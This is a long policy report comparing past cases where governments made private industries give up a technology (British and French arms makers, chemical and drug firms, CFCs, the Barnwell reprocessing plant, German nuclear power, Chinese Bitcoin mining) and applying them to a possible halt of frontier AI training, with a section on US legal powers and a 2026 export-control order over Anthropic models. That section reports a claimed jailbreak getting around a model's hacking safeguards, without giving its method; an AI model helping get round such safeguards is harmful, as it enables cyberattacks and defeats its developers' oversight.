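### Britain kept its private arms makers

In 1935 the British government appointed a Royal Commission, an independent inquiry, to consider banning private arms manufacture and replacing it with a state monopoly. The commission held 22 public sessions, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a campaign group's account. In 1936 the commissioners unanimously rejected a state monopoly, concluding that it might be practicable but was undesirable.

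They reasoned that even if every country nationalized its arms industry, countries without one would still need to buy weapons. The profit might go to taxpayers instead of shareholders, but governments would still have an incentive to sell. They also thought Britain would need private factories in a major war, and that those factories should make arms in peacetime for practice.

The commission called the charges against British firms few and the evidence "scanty," but it had not searched very hard. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member of Parliament who wanted to abolish private manufacture, told the House of Commons that two commissioners had spent a few hours in the files of a single company, Vickers-Armstrong. They still found a plan to bribe a foreign head of state with £50,000, according to Hansard (1937), the official record of debates. Nobody paid the bribe, but the commission censured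 two firms for knowingly allowing the offer. The Nye Committee used company files far more, which probably explains part of the difference between the two inquiries' findings.

The commission wanted much stronger public control. It recommended that a minister be responsible for the supply and cost of all arms and for orders from abroad, and that government factories be able to make some weapons of every type. In May 1937 the government rejected the new ministry, partly because a sweeping reorganization would delay rearmament. By Noel-Baker's count, the government accepted only one of the commission's proposals, and only in part, by ending the open license for exporting military aircraft. He recalled that Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, had described himself to the commission as counsel for the defense of the private firms. The government was on the companies' side, so they hardly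 needed to overcome it.

### France nationalized and rearmed

On 11 August 1936, France's left-wing Popular Front government enacted a law allowing it to expropriate arms companies. Defense Minister Édouard Daladier told the French Senate that countries that wanted peace could show it by following France's example, according to the Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936). Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, had already told Parliament that there was no reason to do so (Hansard, 1936).

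The law let ministers order an expropriation by decree and take possession at once if they made an inventory and paid provisional compensation. If the owner rejected the government's offer, two arbitrators had three months to set a price. They had to base it on the value of the business at the time of the takeover, with no profit to the owner. The owner could appeal to France's highest administrative court.

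By the end of March 1937, the French War and Navy Ministries had taken over twelve factories, groups of factories or workshops, including some belonging to Schneider and Renault. The Air Ministry had no factories of its own and could not supply managers for those it acquired, so it put the assets into six new companies, held a majority of their shares, and kept the industry's technical staff. A government without its own AI laboratory would face a similar shortage of managers. Arms makers that stayed private needed a license, which the government could cancel if they broke the law.

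France had taken control of much of a strategic private industry in less than eight months, and used that control to arm. The army had asked for 9 billion francs, but Daladier thought this too little and raised it to 14 billion over four years, according to Theatrum Belli. The government later expanded the program considerably. The historian Frankenstein, in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, attributes the state's growing role in the economy mainly to the need to rearm against Hitler. In his view, the state became a manufacturer and banker because private initiative had failed.

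Like France, Britain rearmed, but it left its arms industry in private hands. A history of British war production on ibiblio describes "continually mounting requirements" from early 1936. In Hansard's *Arms private manufacture*, Noel-Baker put the government's munitions purchases at about £80 million in a single year, mostly from private firms. Both countries feared Germany, and the threat seems to have mattered much more than who owned the factories. We cannot know how much France would have armed without nationalization, but nothing in this comparison suggests that public ownership held it back.

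### Chemical companies as allies

Chemical companies at first opposed disarmament. When governments discussed poison gas at the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, American munitions companies opposed controls on the chemical industry. A du Pont agent had written newspaper stories under a false name to suggest that France and Britain were building large gas factories. In 1926 chemists' organizations and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service helped keep the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol.

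By the late 1980s the chemical industry had gone from opposing restrictions on chemical weapons to supporting them, although its companies were still private. Representatives of chemical firms and more than 60 governments met in Canberra in 1989 to discuss a ban. Companies opened their plants for trial inspections, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association advised negotiators on how to inspect factories without disrupting them.

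The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and regulates commercial chemicals that a state could use to make them. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities must declare their plants, and international inspectors may visit. The strictness of the rules depends on the chemical. An inspection of a plant that makes common industrial chemicals lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors must protect confidential information, and a company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

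The industry had several reasons to cooperate. Few companies still made chemical weapons, so the industry would lose little business under a ban. Iraq had used Western companies' chemicals and equipment to make poison gas in the 1980s, and firms could distance themselves from such weapons by cooperating. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and the American association warned that the industry could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. When opponents in the Senate argued in 1997 that inspections would expose trade secrets, the association could answer that its members wanted the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

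The government also wanted the treaty. Nixon had kept chemical weapons in 1969, but in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the entire American stockpile once the treaty took effect. Congress was still cautious about inspections, and the law it passed to implement the treaty lets the president refuse some of them on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

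### Drug companies as objectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required little of drug companies in practice because it had no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The protocol would have required companies to declare certain laboratories and production plants and allowed inspectors to visit them.

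The main American drug industry association opposed routine visits. A chemical inspector can learn a lot by measuring how much of a listed substance enters and leaves a plant. Measuring quantities is less useful for germs, because a small sample can multiply into a large stock and the same fermentation tanks can produce a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector would therefore have to look closely at what a company was growing and how, which could reveal its most valuable secrets. Someone who took away a few cells of a specially bred microbe might be able to reproduce it. Drug companies already accepted inspections by American regulators, so they objected mainly to letting foreign inspectors see this information.

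In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol and said no changes to the text could make it acceptable. American officials argued that it would not catch cheaters and would put confidential business information at risk. They also worried about export controls and the secrecy of the government's own research into defenses against biological attack. That September, press reports revealed that this research included secret tests of a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Drug companies gave the administration one of its arguments, but it might have rejected the protocol without them to protect government secrets.

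Both treaties covered weapons that the United States had given up or was prepared to give up, and both affected companies whose main business was not weapons. The chemical industry had helped design inspections it could accept, and it would have lost exports if the United States had not joined the chemical weapons treaty. Drug companies faced a greater risk to their secrets and had no comparable trade incentive to accept that risk.

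An inspector at an AI laboratory might likewise see training methods or model weights that a rival could copy. Rules that limited what inspectors could see, or gave companies access to valuable markets in return, might win over some developers. A halt to frontier training would burden them much more than either treaty burdened chemical or drug companies, because it would stop work on their main product. In that respect, they would be more like the shipbuilders of 1927, who stood to lose work on cruisers they had just been hired to build.

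## Private industries that states forced to abandon a technology

An order to stop frontier training would hit the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments have occasionally targeted a private company's main business in this way, but more often they have made companies give up a technology that brought in a small part of their sales. In the United States, match makers, chemical companies and a nuclear fuel venture all lost a technology in which they had invested their own money, as did German utilities and Chinese Bitcoin miners.

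| Case | Legal lever | Firms' response | Time taken | Compensation | Did the activity move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches, US | Prohibitive tax, with import and export bans | Switched to a safer chemical | 15 months from law to tax | None | No, though some Asian factories kept using white phosphorus |
| CFCs, US and then worldwide | Chemical safety law, then a treaty | Fought limits, then supported a global phase-out | 4 years from first warning to aerosol ban; about 17 more to end most production in rich countries | None | Partly, to developing countries with later deadlines |
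| Commercial plutonium reprocessing, US | Regulator stopped considering licenses | Sued and lost | 8 months from Carter's statement | None | Foreign plants carried on |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Statute ending operating rights | Complied, sued and won in part | 12 years from the 2011 law | About €2.4 billion | Plants could not move; neighbors kept theirs |
| Bitcoin mining, China | Administrative orders and power cuts | Shipped machines abroad or hid | About 2 months for most of it | None | Yes, and some came back covertly |

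### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus was used to make cheap matches that lit on almost any surface, but its fumes rotted the jawbones of people who worked with it. Several European governments agreed at Bern in 1906 to ban these matches. The United States did not join, partly because officials doubted that Congress had the power to forbid a product made and sold within a single state.

Congress did have the power to tax. The White Phosphorus Match Act of April 1912, which took effect in July 1913, taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsaleable. It also banned their import and export.

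A safer chemical, phosphorus sesquisulfide, was already available, but the Diamond Match Company held the American patent on it. Smaller companies feared that a ban on white phosphorus would leave them dependent on Diamond. In January 1911, under pressure from President Taft, Diamond gave up the patent, which ended most of the industry's resistance to a ban. The companies changed an ingredient and kept their factories and customers. Match makers in Japan and China kept using white phosphorus into the 1920s, but they could not sell those matches in the United States.

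### CFCs and DuPont's change of position

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and pushed the spray out of aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard.

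The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, mainly under a 1976 chemical safety law. Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Worried consumers were already buying fewer aerosols, and manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants or a simple pump, so the ban met little resistance. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but most countries did not. By the late 1980s, growing use in refrigeration, foam and electronics had brought world production back to about its earlier peak.

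Replacing the refrigerants was harder. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely, and the industry formed a lobby group to oppose regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont and the lobby group said they would accept international limits on production. An American ban would have shifted business to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too. It would also create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply.

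In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that did not join. DuPont still resisted going further, and in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, which got only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs, announced that it would stop making them altogether.

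Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. In the meantime, some production shifted to China and India. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Carter and the Barnwell plant

A nuclear fuel plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, is the closest precedent for a government slowing frontier AI on its own. Private companies built the plant largely with their own money, and the US government kept it shut to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, although other countries had not agreed to close theirs.

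Barnwell was a reprocessing plant, meant to separate used fuel from power reactors into uranium, plutonium and waste. Plutonium, which can be used in reactors or bombs, makes up about 1 percent of used fuel, according to *Status And Commercial Potential Of The Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (1984) by GAO, Congress's auditors.

For twenty years the government had urged companies to enter this business. According to Judge Yannello's opinion in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the owners' later lawsuit, the Atomic Energy Commission gave a predecessor of the Barnwell venture a contract to run a government plant in Idaho so that it could gain experience. The commission also suggested partners and arranged for the new plant to stand on land from its own Savannah River weapons site. The resulting company, Allied-General Nuclear Services, began building the plant in 1971.

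Allied-General had a permit to build the plant but needed a separate license to operate it. The Atomic Energy Act barred regulators from issuing one if it would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. In November 1971, when a court ruling required new environmental reviews, the Commission let construction continue but warned that it was at the companies' "own risk," according to the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988).

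India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. French and West German companies were soon negotiating to sell similar plants to Pakistan and Brazil. Reprocessing then became an issue in the 1976 US presidential election. In *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, Martinez (2002) thinks opposing reprocessing let Jimmy Carter appeal to environmentalists while assuring the industry that he accepted nuclear power. In September Carter promised to stop the Barnwell plant until it was needed and safe, and to let it run only under multinational control. The few people who noticed took this for campaign rhetoric, according to an account published by PBS. On 28 October President Ford also said that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of proliferation.

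On 7 April 1977, Carter announced that the United States would "defer indefinitely" commercial reprocessing and that Barnwell would receive "neither Federal encouragement nor funding for its completion." The announcement set policy but did not order the company to do anything. The license decision belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that by then regulated the industry.

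When the NRC asked for the president's views, a White House official replied that ending the proceedings would help the president's nonproliferation efforts. On 23 December the NRC ended its study of plutonium fuel and most of the related license cases. Allied-General had not yet opened its plant and could not get permission to do so.

Allied-General and other companies challenged the NRC in court. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld what it understood to be a moratorium of about two years. The court held that the NRC could suspend licensing decisions while it studied the problem, without first finding that any plant was dangerous. Eventually the NRC would have to grant the licenses or make that finding, and the companies could return to court if the delay became unreasonable. The NRC therefore needed much less evidence to delay the plant than to reject it, which is useful to a government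 that is worried about a technology but cannot yet prove that it is dangerous.

The government kept reprocessing fuel for nuclear weapons at its own plants, including Savannah River, next door to Barnwell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), the first President Bush halted weapons reprocessing only in 1992, after the Cold War. In this case, at least, private ownership did not make reprocessing harder to stop. Washington blocked private reprocessing fifteen years before it ended its own, presumably because it still wanted plutonium for bombs.

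### The owners' lawsuit

Allied-General sued for $500 million in March 1983, arguing that the government had effectively taken its plant by refusing to consider the license. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking, a restriction on property so severe that the Constitution requires the government to pay for it.

The companies behind the Barnwell plant had a sympathetic claim. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that it had induced them to enter the business and had used the plant as a "bargaining chip" in international negotiations. Nobody had formally found that Barnwell itself was unsafe.

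Judge Yannello dismissed the claim in 1987 as premature, because the NRC had never rejected the application and Allied-General had not asked the agency to resume work. He added that the company would have lost anyway, because it had invested under a law that made its license depend on public safety and national security, and so had to bear the loss when new concerns arose. He compared it to makers of artificial sweeteners, who may have to withdraw a product if researchers find that it causes cancer.

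The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, ruled in February 1988 that there had been no taking and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case for good. It gave two independent reasons. First, the government may prevent a use of property that endangers the public, and here the danger was the spread of nuclear weapons. Second, the owners had built the plant knowing that regulators could withhold a license on security grounds, even unforeseen ones. Years of official encouragement did not change the result, because the government had never promised a license or signed a contract to provide one. This account relies on a brief by the Justice Department, which won the case, but the brief quotes the opinion at length. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

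NL Industries, one of Allied-General's suppliers, also sued. It had built expensive equipment to carry used fuel to Barnwell, and Carter's decision left it with no fuel to carry. In *NL Industries v. United States*, Nichols (1988) held for the Federal Circuit that the loss of a customer was not a taking, though the company could still sue for breach of contract. If courts followed the same reasoning, a firm that rented computers to an AI laboratory would have little hope of compensation when a state-ordered halt left those computers unused.

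An AI developer would have a better case than Allied-General in one respect. It needs no license to train a model today, so it has not invested with legal notice that the government might refuse one. The Federal Circuit's second reason would therefore be hard to apply to it. The government could still rely on the first, danger to the public, but would have to persuade a court that frontier training was dangerous enough.

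### Reagan lifted the ban and nobody came back

On 8 October 1981 President Reagan announced that he was lifting the "indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing and wanted private companies to take the lead. A week later Allied, one of Barnwell's owners, wrote to the energy secretary that it had concluded reprocessing was commercially impracticable and was halting the project. *Nuclear White Elephant* (Stucker 1982) quotes Gerald Brubaker, a congressional aide, who doubted that lifting the ban would "make any real difference."

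GAO's auditors attributed this to cost. Allied-General valued the plant at nearly $500 million in 1982 prices but estimated that finishing it would cost more than $700 million. It had never built the units that would turn liquid plutonium and radioactive waste into solids, and the waste unit was the most expensive part of the remaining work. Reprocessing would cost $300 to $350 for each kilogram of used fuel, but the uranium and plutonium recovered from it would be worth less than $240.

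Reprocessing made sense when people expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would run short, but by the early 1980s that growth had not happened. The only commercial American reprocessing plant to operate, at West Valley, New York, stopped work in 1972, and its owner left the business in 1976 because of the cost of meeting new safety rules. General Electric built another plant in Illinois that never worked. Carter had argued in his statement that nuclear power could do without reprocessing, and he may therefore have stopped a plant that would have failed anyway.

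The four-year interruption still seems to have mattered. Industry representatives told GAO that they would not consider another plant without some guarantee against a further change of policy. They also wanted decisions on whether they could use plutonium as fuel and what form of waste the government would accept. The NRC's staff said its review would virtually have to start again and would take at least two years. By the end of 1983 Allied-General had dismissed nearly all its technical employees, sold equipment such as boilers and closed the plant.

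The federal government also spent about $89 million over five years on research and maintenance at Allied-General's plant, according to the GAO, and considered buying the plant to store used fuel. The Reagan administration rejected a purchase, and federal money ran out in July 1983. The payments were not compensation, and Allied-General made no profit from them, but they kept the plant in working order for longer than its owners might have.

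A government that had closed its own plant could have reopened it by funding it, but Barnwell's owners had to expect a profit and trust that the next president would not shut them down again. Private ownership helped the restraint outlast the policy that had caused it. The United States still has no commercial reprocessing, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Congressional Research Service Provides Considerations on Reprocessing SNF*. Interest has revived lately. Larson and Holt (2025) note in *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that the House Appropriations Committee has called for commercial reprocessing by 2033.

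### Whether other countries followed

Carter hoped that other governments would follow the American example, but he did not expect much of those that already had plants. According to *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report from April 1977, the United States did not want to stop France and Germany from using theirs, though Carter would urge them not to sell such plants to other countries.

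Other countries mostly continued reprocessing. In 1984 GAO listed larger plants under construction in Britain and France and another planned in Japan. Advocates of reprocessing told GAO that by withdrawing, the United States had lost influence over how other countries guarded their plutonium. More than 30 years later, China, France, India, Japan, Russia and Britain still had active civilian programs, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New IPFM Report* (2015). Britain has since stopped.

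In a passage quoted by WISE International, an antinuclear group, the panel describes a steady decline in reprocessing. It attributes the decline to wider recognition of the problems with reprocessing, and says that "entrenched bureaucracies" slowed it by defending national programs. If the panel is right, poor economics persuaded more governments to give up reprocessing than Carter did, and the most stubborn resistance came from officials rather than shareholders.

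Carter had more success with exports. In 1978 France withdrew from its deal to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, and the plant that West Germany had agreed to supply to Brazil never opened. The NRC argued that year that the United States would lose credibility if it denied other countries reprocessing while pursuing it at home. But France had announced in December 1976, before Carter took office, that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and American diplomats had been pressing France and West Germany directly. It is unclear how much Barnwell's closure contributed.

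### German nuclear power

The German government closed a working nuclear industry that supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity. In 2000 it agreed with the utilities on how much more power each reactor could generate, and parliament wrote these quotas into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in 2010, but reversed course a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. A law of August 2011 ended the operating rights of eight reactors immediately and set closing dates for the other nine.

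The utilities complied but went to court. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It held that parliament could end nuclear power to protect the public, and that this was not expropriation because the state had acquired nothing from the companies. But the fixed closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from using all of their 2002 quotas. Companies had also invested in their reactors after the 2010 extension, reasonably expecting to keep running them. The court required parliament to remedy both problems.

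Parliament's first attempt failed in the same court in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion. In return, the utilities dropped their claims, including one for more than €4 billion that Swedish state-owned Vattenfall had brought to international arbitration.

EnBW was the one utility that had not brought a constitutional complaint. It belonged almost entirely to the state of Baden-Württemberg and local authorities, and German public bodies generally cannot claim constitutional property rights against the state. Private owners could, which supports the view that they are harder to restrain. But their lawsuits changed what the government paid and did not keep any reactors open. The government later let the last three reactors run until April 2023, three and a half months past their deadline, because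 of a gas shortage after Russia cut supplies in 2022.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger, and earn new coins for doing so. China had most of the world's miners when a committee of its cabinet called for a crackdown on 21 May 2021, citing financial risk. Over the next two months, provincial officials ordered mines to close and power companies cut off their electricity. In September, the central government listed mining among the industries to be eliminated. The miners got no compensation and had little prospect of challenging the orders in court.

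The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, tracks mining through location data from some of the pools in which miners combine their computing power. It put China's share of the world total at about three quarters in September 2019 and a little under half in the spring of 2021, and recorded no mining there in July and August.

Many miners shipped their machines abroad. Total computing power fell by about half but recovered before the end of 2021. By January 2022 the United States had about 38 percent of it and Kazakhstan had 13 percent.

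China's recorded share also jumped back to 22 percent in September 2021. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought that some miners had kept working in secret, hiding their location behind foreign internet connections, and had become less careful once the first wave of closures passed. The zero recorded in July was therefore probably wrong. The government seems to have removed only part of the industry, even with wide powers, few legal constraints and control of the electricity supply.

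### Which conditions went with success

In all five cases a government acted against an industry, so they leave out every proposal that lobbyists blocked beforehand. They also leave out some well-known failures, such as the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which was repealed. The cases can therefore suggest which conditions matter, but they cannot show how often a government would succeed.

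A ban's success also depends on whether the goal is to stop the activity inside the country or everywhere. Only China's ban clearly fell short at home, but just two, the bans on matches and CFCs, stopped the activity everywhere.

**Few firms and visible plants.** A handful of companies dominated each of the four industries that stopped, and their large plants were easy for inspectors to find. Chinese miners were far more numerous, and although their biggest sites were conspicuous, they could split up and hide. Because having few firms and having visible plants occurred together, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

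The share of revenue at stake seems to have mattered less than one might expect. DuPont resisted for 14 years over about 2 percent of its revenue. The German utilities had far more to lose, but their reactors still closed. Firms with more at stake are likely to fight harder and cost the government more, but they did not win in these cases.

**Substitute products** made it easier for companies to give up a technology. Match makers and aerosol companies switched quickly because they could keep selling similar products. DuPont gave up CFCs once it expected to sell their replacements. Utilities could buy fresh uranium instead of reprocessing fuel. German power companies had coal, gas and a growing supply of renewable electricity, but the government delayed the nuclear shutdown when gas ran short. Bitcoin miners had no good alternative use for their machines, which helps explain why so many moved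 them.

Governments could stop an activity at home on their own, as the United States did with nuclear fuel reprocessing and Germany with nuclear power, but they needed other countries' cooperation to stop it worldwide. Growth in other uses of CFCs soon offset the American ban on CFC aerosols, while the Montreal Protocol, which backed its limits with trade restrictions, ended nearly all CFC production.

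Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition because it has few developers and large data centers. Like Bitcoin mines, these data centers are full of specialized chips that an owner could ship elsewhere. But a miner can work with a single machine in a shed, while a frontier training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, so the training run would be easier to find, at least for now.

Google and Meta could survive a long halt because they earn most of their money from advertising, although they also use AI to sell ads. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business outside AI and would probably resist as hard as the German utilities did.

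AI companies only partly meet the condition of having a substitute. If they were barred from training, they could keep selling their existing models and might develop narrower systems for uses such as drug discovery. Neither would replace the prospect of much more capable models, which is what investors are paying for. No other government has committed to halting frontier training, so an American halt would start out more like Carter's than like the Montreal Protocol.

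A ban on AI training might also be much easier to undo. Barnwell stayed closed after 1981 largely because reprocessing was unprofitable. AI companies already have customers who spend billions of dollars a year on their models, so they would probably resume training as soon as they could if a president lifted the ban.

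## What the US government can already order AI companies to do

No federal statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an AI model. But the government has older powers over exports, defense supplies, its own suppliers and consumer fraud, and in June 2026 it used one of them to take two finished models off the market worldwide in a single evening. Congress wrote none of these laws with frontier AI in mind, so their reach is partly uncertain.

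| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A national security risk from foreign access to an item | Exports, and perhaps foreign nationals' use of a model | Training and use by Americans at home |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Dealings in which a foreign party has an interest | Purely domestic work |
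| Defense Production Act: priority orders | A national defense need | Work that the government's order displaces | Work the company can do with its remaining capacity |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | A need for information to carry out the Act | Nothing directly | Training, internal use and release |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | A threat to national defense, and the attorney general's approval | Whatever the companies agree to stop | Companies that stay out |
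| Invention secrecy orders | A patent application that would harm national security if published | Disclosure of the invention | The company's own use of it |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A finding that a supplier endangers government systems | Government purchases, and contractors' use in government work | Training, and sales to everyone else |
| Consumer-protection action | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | The practice, and sometimes a model built on misused data | Most dangers that do not involve consumers |

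### The letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and that none had found a "universal jailbreak," a trick that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

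Within days, another company told the government it had found a way around the safeguards. According to Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN learned that the company was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, the company needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The export control statute allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

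The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, except permanent residents, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It argued that if officials recalled every company's products over jailbreaks this narrow, they would stop nearly all new releases.

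David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities.

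Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department the following Monday. Co-founder Tom Brown reportedly took over the negotiations from chief executive Dario Amodei, whom the administration disliked. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*. The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

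On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Neither side disclosed which risks they had dealt with, so other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar letter. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," as if the company needed the government's approval to sell it.

### Whether using a model is an export

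Lutnick's notice was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department notifies one firm that it needs an export license for a named item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires. The department has often sent them to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

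Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice because the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

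The department relied on the concept of a deemed export to restrict people inside the United States. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Ohio gives a controlled design to a German colleague, the law treats the design as exported to Germany. It is difficult to decide what Anthropic released with Fable, because customers get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code.

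The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. In 2016 the department explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown also object, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, that the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under these controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

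The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy part of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese companies doing this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous outputs.

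In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for cutting off access first and arguing about the technical evidence later. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether Congress authorized the department to do it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard Law Review essay is more skeptical and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain." The courts may not resolve the question soon. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies,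 so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution.

The uncertainty did not delay the order. Anthropic thought the government was wrong but shut the models off the same evening. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, so it was a poor time to risk a criminal case.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models." It also directed other agencies to help design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing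 it to other partners, and could work with officials to choose who got it early.

The president also specified that this part of the order did not authorize mandatory licensing, which forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. An executive order could not have created a licensing system on its own, because a president needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies.

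Officials next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. OpenAI had planned a general release, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news." On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

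The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. It argues that every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic and will treat a government request as an order. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because officials act after a release and without a clear standard.

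The present system resembles licensing in the pressure it puts on companies, but a company that releases a model without asking permission still breaks no law. A licensing statute would also give companies published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, which they currently lack. Officials can ask for almost anything under the present system, but they have less legal authority to rely on than a statute would give them if a company refuses and is willing to sue.

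The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Early access would give officials some of the information they lost when the government revoked Biden's reporting rules, but only about companies that take part. The executive order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model that posed no hacking risk but helped people design biological viruses could fall below the threshold.

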